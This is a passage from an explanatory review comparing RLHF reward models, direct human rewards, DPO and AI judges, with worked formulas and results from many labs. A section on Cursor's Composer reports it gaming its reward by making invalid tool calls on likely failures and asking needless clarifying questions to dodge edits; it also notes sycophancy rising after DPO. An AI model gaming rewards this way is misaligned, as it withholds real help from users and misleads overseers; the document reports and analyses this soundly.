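4. Turn the share of votes for the second policy into a difference in reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a share of $p$ means a difference of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so 60% of the votes means 0.41.
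5. Average the differences over all pairs, multiply by $d/\mu$, and move the original policy that far along $v$. If the average is negative, move it the opposite way.

Dividing by $\mu$ turns the difference into a slope. Multiplying by $d$ compensates for one random direction capturing only a small part of the gradient. "Zeroth-order" means the method estimates the gradient only from how well each version does. No network has to predict rewards, but the method still needs the Bradley-Terry model or a similar assumption to turn votes into reward differences.

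The price is a huge number of votes. Zhang and Ying prove that after $T$ updates, for tasks of $H$ steps, the expected squared size of the remaining gradient is at most on the order of

$$\frac{Hd}{T} \;+\; d^2\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}} \;+\; H\sqrt{\frac{d^3}{N}}$$

If the number of parameters $d$ doubles, keeping the first term constant takes twice as many updates. Keeping the second constant takes about 16 times as many people per pair, because $d^2$ grows fourfold and $M$ is under a square root. Keeping the third constant takes eight times as many pairs. The total number of votes is the product of the updates, people per pair and pairs, so it grows as $d^8$, or 256-fold with each doubling. Going from 100 parameters to the 1.3 billion of Stiennon and colleagues' smaller summarization policy would multiply the votes by about $10^{57}$. This is an upper bound, and the method may need far fewer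 votes in practice, but the guarantee isn't useful for a language model.

Zhang and Ying tested the method on a five-by-five grid, where the policy had 100 parameters and its moves went the wrong way 40% of the time. For each update, 1,000 simulated voters judged each of 1,000 pairs, giving a million votes. The final policy earned an average reward of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for a reward model with PPO, but the margins of error overlap. With a different model of how people vote and only 100 voters per pair, the method beat the reward model by 2.02 to 1.63.

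### Products with millions of reactions

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, gets its ratings from people using the product. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how the company trains the model on these reactions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

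$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so it pays to show one only when that chance is above 25%. The reward Cursor actually uses also takes into account the size of the suggestion and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor considered training a separate model to predict acceptance and using it to filter out bad suggestions, but chose to change the Tab model itself so that it would produce fewer of them. The new model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions per request barely changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). The improvement came from showing programmers fewer suggestions they would have rejected. Cursor didn't report a comparison with the filter.

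Each training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, because Cursor has to release the updated model and wait for users to react. At that pace, the 3,900 updates in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization run would take at least eight months. Cursor can train with fewer steps because each one draws on a lot of data. The Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day, or at least 25 million per step.

In 2026, the company applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can release an updated version of the model as often as every five hours. In a live test, Composer's edits were 2.3% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies.

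Composer also learned ways to earn reward without helping users. It calls tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally threw out examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In another case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

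In both cases Composer had found a way to avoid being scored. Tab deliberately gets a reward of zero for doing nothing, because silence is often the best suggestion, but a similar escape rewarded Composer for not doing the job. Both exploits worked without fooling a user or a reward model, because the weakness was in the rules that turned reactions into numbers. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such cheating easier to catch, since a user who still has a broken program will complain, but their argument covers only failures that users notice.

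### Learned models behind the reactions

For Tab, the programmer's choice determines the reward without a learned model. Composer's case is less clear, because its developers say they distill user responses into reward signals but don't explain how. Recognizing a dissatisfied reply requires interpreting text. In *Continually improving our agent harness* (April 2026), Heule and Katz wrote that Cursor uses a language model to read users' replies and judge whether they were satisfied. They describe this as a way to measure quality in live tests and don't say whether the same judgments serve as rewards in training.

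Meta's research on user conversations relies on learned models at almost every step. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o classified 27% of the users' messages as new attempts at an earlier request with some feedback on the previous answer, and only 1% as expressing satisfaction. In the first of the paper's two methods, a language model rewrites the answer to follow the feedback, and DPO trains the policy to prefer the rewrite to the original.

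A reward model then scores the rewrites and discards any that fall below the original answer. With this filtering and other quality checks, training improved results by 23.4 points on a test based on real users' conversations and 17.7 points on standard benchmarks, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 points without them.

Part of the noise may come from how the team built the data. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, they replaced those answers with new ones from a Llama model but kept the users' messages. A user's complaint could then refer to a flaw the new answer didn't have. Complaints about the policy's own answers might need less filtering.

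The paper's second method has even less to do with direct ratings. It samples 64 answers to each request, and a reward model picks the best and worst for training. The user's only influence is through a summary of their preferences that a language model writes from earlier conversations.

Meta has also trained a reward model to predict when users would give a reply a "love" reaction, using a million conversations, 10% of which had one (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). The model gave high scores to warm farewells and was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Using the reactions directly as the reward wouldn't necessarily have helped, because users often gave them to encouraging messages and friendly goodbyes.

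Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, ran a live comparison between using user reactions directly as the reward and using a reward model. Its policy recommends videos instead of writing text. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), the direct reward was +1 for a video the user watched for unusually long, given its length and the user's habits, −1 for a video the user disliked, and 0 for any other video. The direct reward increased the time people spent on the main app by 0.30% over the previous system, compared with 0.27% for the reward model. Comments rose by only 0.9%, compared with 15.5% for the reward model, and likes by 2.4%, compared with 6.6%.

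Much of this difference probably comes from the reward model combining several goals, while the direct reward counted mainly viewing time. The reward model was also at a disadvantage because it needed new recommendations to score, and Kuaishou had the resources to generate them for only 1% of users.

Direct feedback worked better when it included reactions to the new system's own recommendations. When the feedback covered only the older system's choices, people spent more time in the app but watched 0.9% fewer videos. When it also covered the new system's choices, with about the same total amount of data, they watched 0.7% more.

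## The case for training the policy on comparisons alone

Using human ratings as the reward removes the reward model but keeps reinforcement learning, while direct preference optimization (DPO) removes both. DPO trains the policy on stored comparisons, much as developers train a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived the method from the KL-penalized objective that standard RLHF optimizes.

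### From the KL penalty to a classification loss

For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It takes the reference model's probabilities, raises those of outputs with high rewards, and divides by the normalizer $Z(x)$ so that they add up to 1. To see why nothing does better, rewrite the objective for one prompt as

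$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_r$.

Nobody can use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its best policy:

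$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The normalizer is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. The last step is to replace $\pi_r$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$. Without the normalizer, this leaves the policy's implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times a log-ratio of two probabilities:

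$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

DPO uses the reward model's loss but puts the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. With $y_c$ as the chosen output and $y_r$ as the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

Every policy is the best policy for some reward, and DPO adjusts the policy until that reward fits the raters' choices.

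Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and the log-ratios are 2 for the chosen output and −1 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to give the chosen output and 0.37 times as likely to give the rejected one. Multiplying the log-ratios by $\beta$ gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.1. The margin is 0.3, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the chosen output is only 57%, even though the policy has shifted the odds between the two outputs 20-fold. A prediction of 73% would require a shift of about 22,000-fold.

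Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, weighted by $\beta$ times the predicted chance that the rater would choose the rejected one. Training therefore pushes harder on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, as it does when training a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

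### What DPO saves

Supporters of DPO mainly argue that it is simpler. It replaces two training stages with one. Developers have no reward model to train, store or update as the policy changes, and the policy doesn't generate any text during training. Training only requires computing the probabilities of two stored outputs under the policy and the frozen reference model.

DPO reduces computing and engineering costs, but it needs human comparisons just as a reward model does. For developers who already have a public dataset of comparisons, though, those costs make up most of the total.

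Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2-large wrote movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model. It also beat PPO trained on the classifier's own scores, which contain no reward model error. Since both methods had the same objective, PPO must have optimized it badly in that run. The result is therefore stronger evidence that reinforcement learning is difficult than that learning a reward model makes the policy worse.

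The second task was summarizing Reddit posts, with human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its instructions mentioned conciseness and 47% when they didn't, so DPO's four-point lead over PPO in GPT-4's judgments is weak evidence.

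On the third task, single-turn dialogue, DPO did about as well as picking the best of 128 outputs with a reward model. The team had no working PPO policy for this task. They tried a publicly available one but couldn't get it to beat the untrained base model.

### When preferences don't fit Bradley-Terry

The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy can represent the optimum, and that the stored outputs cover what matters.

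If most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce their choices. A separate reward model doesn't help, because it normally gives each output a single reward too. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) examines a related assumption of the Bradley-Terry model, that the odds of choosing one output over another don't depend on the other options. It proves that training under this assumption can fail with or without a separate reward model, since both methods lead to the same policy when a best-fitting reward exists.

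Unanimous raters cause a different problem. If every label for a pair agrees, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy moves further from the reference, because the logistic function reaches 100% only at an infinite margin. Many datasets have only one label per pair, which has the same effect. A reward model's scores can grow for the same reason, but developers can rescale them before training the policy, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

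### When the policy can't represent the optimum

The derivation assumes that the policy can give any probability to any output. A real network's outputs share parameters, so changing one probability changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest reward the policy can represent, and that the measure of closeness depends on which pairs are most common in the dataset.

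Their example has three outputs, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, $\theta$, and gives the outputs probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising the probability of A always lowers that of B. The policy starts at $\theta = 0$, with all three outputs equally likely.

Now suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. Raters usually prefer A, so DPO increases $\theta$ to fit those labels and makes B, the best output, less likely. A reward model trained on the same data can score each output separately. With enough data, even a small share of comparisons involving B is enough to learn that B is best, and reinforcement learning then lowers $\theta$. With $\beta = 1$, the results are:

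| | True reward | Starting policy | DPO | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 2 | 33% | 67% | 9% |
| Probability of B | 3 | 33% | 9% | 66% |
| Probability of C | 1 | 33% | 24% | 25% |
| Average true reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.42 |

In an example with a one-parameter policy, DPO leaves the policy worse than it started, even with unlimited, correctly modeled preference data. A language model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible outputs, so the problem could still arise, though the example doesn't show how large the effect would be. Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix that adds variables to the loss. In their tests on language models, it matched held-out human preferences better than plain DPO.

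### When stored outputs miss what matters

DPO learns only from the outputs in its dataset. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyzes a single training step and finds that an output that never appears in the data gives the policy no preference signal. In a real network, training still changes that output's probability through shared parameters, but no label determines whether the change is an improvement. Developers can reduce this problem by collecting comparisons of new outputs.

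Stored outputs can also differ too much from what the policy would write. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to teach a small language model to refuse unsafe requests, using human-written refusals as the chosen outputs. The model assigned these refusals very low probability, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other skills. The developers avoided both problems by prompting the model to write its own refusals and using those instead.

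### When both probabilities fall

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, which were 2 and −1 in the worked example. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same margin of 0.3 and the same loss, but the chosen output is then only 37% as likely as under the reference model. Both outputs have become less likely, so the probability they lost must go to other outputs, which may be better or worse.

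Shifting all of a reward model's scores by the same amount is harmless, because only the differences between scores matter. But a policy can't lower all its probabilities together, because they have to add up to 1.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen output's probability. They trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No", averaged over ten runs, fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

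The proposed explanation is based on how a language model picks a word, which is by comparing an internal vector with a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary. DPO moves the internal vector in the direction that separates "No" from "Never". Because the two words have similar meanings, much of what they share, including negation, cancels out of that direction. The move can therefore make an unrelated word more likely, or even a word with the opposite meaning.

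The effect can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two outputs had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop, and worked better than the common remedy of adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen outputs.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the displacement extends to test data. It also notes that the usual way of building datasets, having several language models answer the same prompt, tends to produce pairs of similar answers. Displacement is often harmless, since the probability may go to a paraphrase of the chosen answer. But the training loss doesn't distinguish harmless cases from harmful ones, so developers have to check the policy's outputs.

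### Nika and colleagues: the sizes of the two classes

Which method needs more comparisons depends partly on whether the reward or the policy is harder to represent. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, studied a simplified case. The reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features of the output, and the policy's log-probabilities are, apart from normalization, a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the gap between the trained policy's true reward and the best possible one is on the order of

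$$\text{reward model: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

These expressions leave out constants, how well the data cover the features, and the reward a policy gives up by staying close to the reference.

If $\beta$ stays fixed, doubling the number of comparisons halves DPO's error but reduces the reward model's error by only 29%. But these errors omit the reward lost by staying near the reference, which grows with $\beta$. In this theory, the reward model method can avoid that loss by setting $\beta$ to zero. DPO can't, because $\beta$ is in the denominator of its error. Its best compromise is to make $\beta$ proportional to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives an error on the order of $\sqrt{d_P/n}$.

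The two bounds then differ only in the number of features. If the reward depends on 100 features and the policy on 10,000, DPO needs about 100 times as many comparisons to reach the same bound. With equal numbers of features and a fixed $\beta$, DPO does better when comparisons far outnumber features and worse when comparisons are scarce. Nika and colleagues consider such scarcity usual for large language models.

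The advantage can reverse if the reward model can't represent the true reward. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the closest reward the model can represent is off by up to 0.1. The model could overrate a mediocre output by 0.1 and underrate the best one by 0.1, so the policy could lose up to 0.2. More comparisons don't remove this loss, because they only help the model find that closest reward more precisely.

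For DPO, the corresponding error is at most the same 0.2, and it can shrink toward zero as developers collect more comparisons and lower $\beta$, because DPO doesn't have to fit the true reward within the limited reward class. DPO still needs a policy class that comes close to the best policy, a condition that fails in Gopalan and colleagues' example.

### Shi and colleagues: which model is the weak one

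*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods for each combination of strong and weak models. A "strong" model can represent the true reward or the best policy exactly. The table assumes unlimited data and perfect training, and measures success by true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Strong reward model | Weak reward model |
|---|---|---|
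| Strong policy | Both methods reach the best policy | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| Weak policy | The reward model method is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can win |

When the policy is weak, training DPO on fresh outputs may not close its gap with RLHF. DPO and RLHF perform equally well when the policy and the reward model are weak in exactly the same way, but DPO on fresh outputs can outperform both.

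InstructGPT's developers trained a policy with 175 billion parameters using a reward model with only 6 billion. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy's job is harder. A reward model only has to give a finished answer one score. To represent the same preferences, a policy has to choose each token according to how well the answer is likely to turn out from there, which depends on both the reward and the reference model's probabilities. A reward model can therefore be much smaller than the policy and still work acceptably, so its size alone is not a reason to prefer DPO.

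With limited data, this difference can also make DPO need more comparisons. Shi and colleagues constructed a two-token task where only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's squared error is on the order of $k \log d / n$, while DPO's is at least on the order of $d/n$, because the policy has to learn values that depend on all the features. They cite work in which 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features were enough. With 4,096 features and 5% of them relevant, the second expression is only about 2.4 times the first.

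Even that advantage depends on a feature-selection method that is generally impractical to compute. The practical alternative has a weaker guarantee, $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The lower bound on DPO's error applies only when $n$ is at least on the order of $d^2$, and in that range the weaker guarantee doesn't prove any advantage for the reward model.

Shi and colleagues also ran small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The reward model method performed better when only the policy was weakened, and DPO on fresh outputs performed better when only the reward model was weakened. In separate tests with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit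 reward when data were scarce.

A weak reward model may be part of the reason DPO beat PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, but it can't explain why DPO also beat PPO trained on the true sentiment scores.

### DPO in open models

DPO remains common in open models, often as one stage among several. *WildTrace* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical components of current training after pretraining. Developers often use a reward model or an AI judge to build the comparisons for DPO.

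*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese project that uses DPO as the final training stage, with no reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model wrote four answers to each prompt, and an AI judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored them, on a scale of 1 to 10 for most prompts. The team paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest if the best scored above 6 and the gap was at least 2 points, then dropped pairs whose answers differed too much in length. This produced about 155,000 pairs for the smaller model and 144,000 for the larger. They set $\beta$ to 0.5, so the policy needs to shift the odds between two answers only about 7-fold to predict a 73% preference.

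Index SLM also sampled answers from language models, but for writing tasks it scored them with its own reward model. For tasks with detailed instructions, people built and labeled the pairs. Both projects therefore kept a scorer but used it before training the policy rather than during training.

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, has a DPO stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For the version that reasons at length before answering, the team took each chosen answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and each rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, without judging individual answers (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Training Olmo to imitate more of the larger model's answers had made it worse, but training it to prefer them to the smaller model's answers helped. This method, called delta learning, relies on the larger model usually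 being better.

For the Instruct version, which answers without long reasoning, the team combined delta learning with judged comparisons. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 pairs of each kind, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, plus 10,000 pairs from longer conversations.

Delta learning is inexpensive, but the larger model's answers differ from the smaller one's in more than quality. Sycophantic agreement, or agreeing with users to please them, more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after DPO. It rose less after training on only the judged pairs than after training on only the delta-learning pairs. In a small-model test, *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) replaced the answers in an older dataset with answers from two Qwen3 models of different sizes, and the new pairs worked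 less well than the originals.

DPO can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026) describes training a research assistant on comparisons taken from key decisions in earlier research sessions, such as whether to search for evidence before answering. By the time reinforcement learning began, the assistant had learned from these comparisons to use its search tools and not to invent sources.

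## The case for an AI judge in place of a trained reward model

An AI judge lets developers score outputs without training a reward model. If a general-purpose language model can judge an output for a fraction of a cent, developers can afford to have it judge every output the policy produces. If the scarcity of judgments were the only reason to train a reward model, developers with a good judge would stop training them. Some have stopped, but others still train reward models because they want cheaper scores, steadier scores or a closer match to particular raters.

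### AI labels with and without a reward model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) began in 2022 with Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which trained a reward model on a mixture of human and AI comparisons. Anthropic didn't compare the two kinds of label in that project, but a Google team did in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024). The team also tried leaving out the reward model.

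In the standard version, the judge was a large PaLM 2 model. It read instructions, a Reddit post and two summaries, wrote out its reasoning, and answered "1" or "2". The team used the probabilities of the two answers as the label, so a label could be 60/40 instead of a plain choice. They asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the summaries, because the order affected the answer. They then trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels, and trained a policy against each.

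Human raters were evenly split, 50% to 50%, between the summarization policy trained with AI labels and the one trained with human labels. There was no significant difference on helpful dialogue. On harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of responses harmless from the policy trained with AI labels and 76% from the one trained with human labels.

In the direct version, the judge scores each fresh summary from 1 to 10 while the policy trains. The reward is the average score, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each number:

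$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid x,y)$$

If the judge gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the score is 7.4. The training program then rescales the score to between −1 and 1.

To save computing, the team used a small judge, the same size as the policy, for direct scoring. The fairest comparison is therefore with a reward model trained on that small judge's labels. Raters tend to favor longer summaries, so the last column estimates the win rate if both summaries were equally long.

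| Summarization policies compared | First policy's win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model on human labels vs. starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Reward model on large judge's labels vs. starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Reward model on small judge's labels vs. starting model | 68% | 59% |
| Small judge scoring directly vs. starting model | 74% | 65% |
| Small judge scoring directly vs. reward model on its labels | 60% | 56% |

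Having the AI judge score outputs directly worked better than using a reward model trained on its judgments. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the reward model copies the judge imperfectly and becomes outdated as the policy's outputs move away from those the reward model was trained on.

Their own figures cast some doubt on the first reason. The small judge agreed with human comparisons 62.7% of the time, while the reward model trained on its labels agreed 66.4%. The test sets differed, but the judge's should have been easier because it contained only comparisons that the raters felt sure about. The reward model may have done better because training averaged out some of the judge's noise. The direct method also asked the judge for a rating instead of a comparison, which could account for part of the gain.

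The team estimated that an AI label cost $0.06, at GPT-4's 2023 prices and with each pair judged in both orders, and that a human label cost $0.67. Labeling the 92,000 comparisons in the summarization dataset would therefore cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people. But with direct scoring, the developer pays for every output in every training run. Even at one cent per score, the 1 million summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' training run would cost $10,000. In 2023, the low price of AI labels was therefore a strong reason to replace the raters but a weaker reason to replace the reward model.

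### Judges with written criteria

A judge asked for one overall score has to decide for itself what matters. Many developers now give it a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt, and ask for a yes or no on each. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for turning the answers into a reward, where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not:

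$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives a weight of 5 to the right diagnosis, 3 to explaining when to see a doctor, and −2 to recommending needless antibiotics. An answer that gives the right diagnosis, doesn't explain when to see a doctor, and doesn't recommend antibiotics earns $(5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7$.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI models used reference answers in medicine and science to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) cites relative gains from this method of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7% on a set of hard science questions, compared with judges that gave a single rating.

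*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested judges with and without criteria, and two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Each scorer chose the better of two outputs from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and DPO trained the model on these choices. The checklist method also used small programs to check items such as required keywords.

| Scorer | IFEval | InFoBench |
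|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| AI judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| AI judge with checklist and programs | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Without a checklist, the same judge made the model worse on both benchmarks. The paper's title is too strong, though. IFEval and InFoBench test whether answers meet lists of explicit requirements, which suits a checklist. On AlpacaEval, which uses ordinary requests, Skywork beat the checklist by a large margin. Both reward models were also off the shelf, so the experiment doesn't show what a reward model trained for these instructions could do.

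### What laboratories use

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has gone furthest in dropping the traditional reward model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rules and test cases score easily verified tasks, and the policy itself judges the rest using rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains the policy both to answer and to judge, with what the company calls "a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

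NVIDIA also uses a judge that reasons in writing, but trains it on a large body of human preferences. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company used reinforcement learning to train a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as a judge, using human comparisons and some synthetic safety data. It chose this design over a Bradley-Terry reward model because earlier work found that such judges generalize better. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge describes the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them.

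NVIDIA's judge is still a reward model in the sense used here, since it is a separate network trained on labels to predict raters' choices. Unlike older reward models, it writes out its reasons before giving a number. A laboratory can therefore stop using reward models that output only a number and still depend on human comparisons.

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, uses both AI judges and trained reward models. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a reward model trained on human preferences, alongside AI feedback and rules. Its successor, *GLM-5* (2026), combines rules, outcome reward models and judges that write out their verdicts, because each has different weaknesses.

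When a program can check the answer, developers may need neither a reward model nor a judge. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, trained its Mellum 2 model with reinforcement learning only on mathematics and executable code (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026, *Mellum 2 Technical Report*). Such checks need correct answers or tests instead of preferences, and they can miss bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that adds criteria to penalize such reasoning, and a study in which rubrics and programmatic checks together beat either alone.

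People also contribute to rubrics. In *Autorubric* (2026), experts curated an average of 7.44 criteria for each of 402 prompts. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write the criteria and rewards it when its rubric scores the report people preferred above the one they rejected. *EnGRICH* (2026) extracts criteria from people's written critiques and applies those criteria to comparisons that came without critiques. In each case, a small amount of detailed human work guides a much larger number of AI verdicts.

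### Why some developers still train reward models

The first reason is that an AI judge takes more compute per score. A judge that writes out its reasoning generates hundreds of tokens or more, while a conventional reward model reads the output once and returns a number. NVIDIA's judge in Nemotron-Cascade 2 compares every pair of responses to a prompt, so 16 responses would need 120 written comparisons, while a conventional reward model would produce just 16 scores. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training AI agents, identifies this kind of scoring as a main bottleneck on training speed.

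However, an AI judge can now cost very little money. In the Autorubric experiment, a Gemini model judged 50 training steps for about $12. Each step had 32 prompts with 8 outputs each, so the model scored 12,800 outputs in total. At that rate, 1 million outputs would cost less than $1,000. Cost is a much better argument for a reward model when a judge has to be large, read long agent sessions or try out software.

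Conventional reward models may also be more accurate than AI judges at small sizes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that they outperformed judges that write critiques when both had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The judges improved substantially at 32 billion, while conventional reward models gained little even at 70 billion.

Another reason to train a reward model is that AI judges can be inconsistent. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, their large judge chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the small one did so in 56%. A judge can also give the same output different scores on different tries, so the checklist experiment averaged 25 scores for each item, which made judging the slowest part of the process. Averaging doesn't always help, though. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 judgments with randomly varied reasoning,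 agreement with people fell from 78% to as low as 73%.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) takes another approach, using several judges and making their disagreement part of the training signal. A conventional reward model avoids this noise because it normally gives an output the same score every time, although that score may be consistently wrong.

The third reason is that a reward model can learn what a particular group of people likes, whereas a general-purpose judge applies a general standard of quality. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on websites built by AI models. Users of Arena, a service for comparing models, had tried pairs of websites and voted for the better one in each. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on 20,160 of these votes, along with recordings of an AI agent using each site. The reward model predicted the winner of newer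 votes 70.8% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the best prompted judge. The paper's introduction reports 70.2% for the reward model instead, so its lead was between one and two points.

Chi and colleagues then used a reward model for reinforcement learning on 14,000 prompts. To save time and money, this one was given only recordings of random clicks and typing, without the code. Compared with a policy trained against a reward model that was given only code, the new policy wrote 35.7% less code, and 88.5% of its websites built successfully, up from 81.3%. Among sites that worked, its win rate against the starting model was 6.7 percentage points higher, according to an AI judge that Arena had calibrated to its users' votes.

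This shows that training a reward model on human votes is still worthwhile in 2026, but not that it beats using a judge as the reward, because the team didn't train a policy with a judge. The clearest advantage of the reward model in the reinforcement learning run was cheap scoring, and it probably wasn't more accurate than the prompted judge. A version without code reached only 69.0% with recordings of a capable agent, and random clicking lowered accuracy further.

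### Whose standard the judge applies

Liu and colleagues explain that, in statistical terms, RLAIF replaces the probability that a person prefers one output with the probability that the judge does, so developers have to measure how closely the two match. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the large judge with the best prompts agreed with people 78% of the time on summaries, 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness. People agree with one another on 73–77% of summary comparisons, but the judge's 78% comes from the comparisons that raters felt sure about, so it doesn't show that the judge is as reliable as a person.

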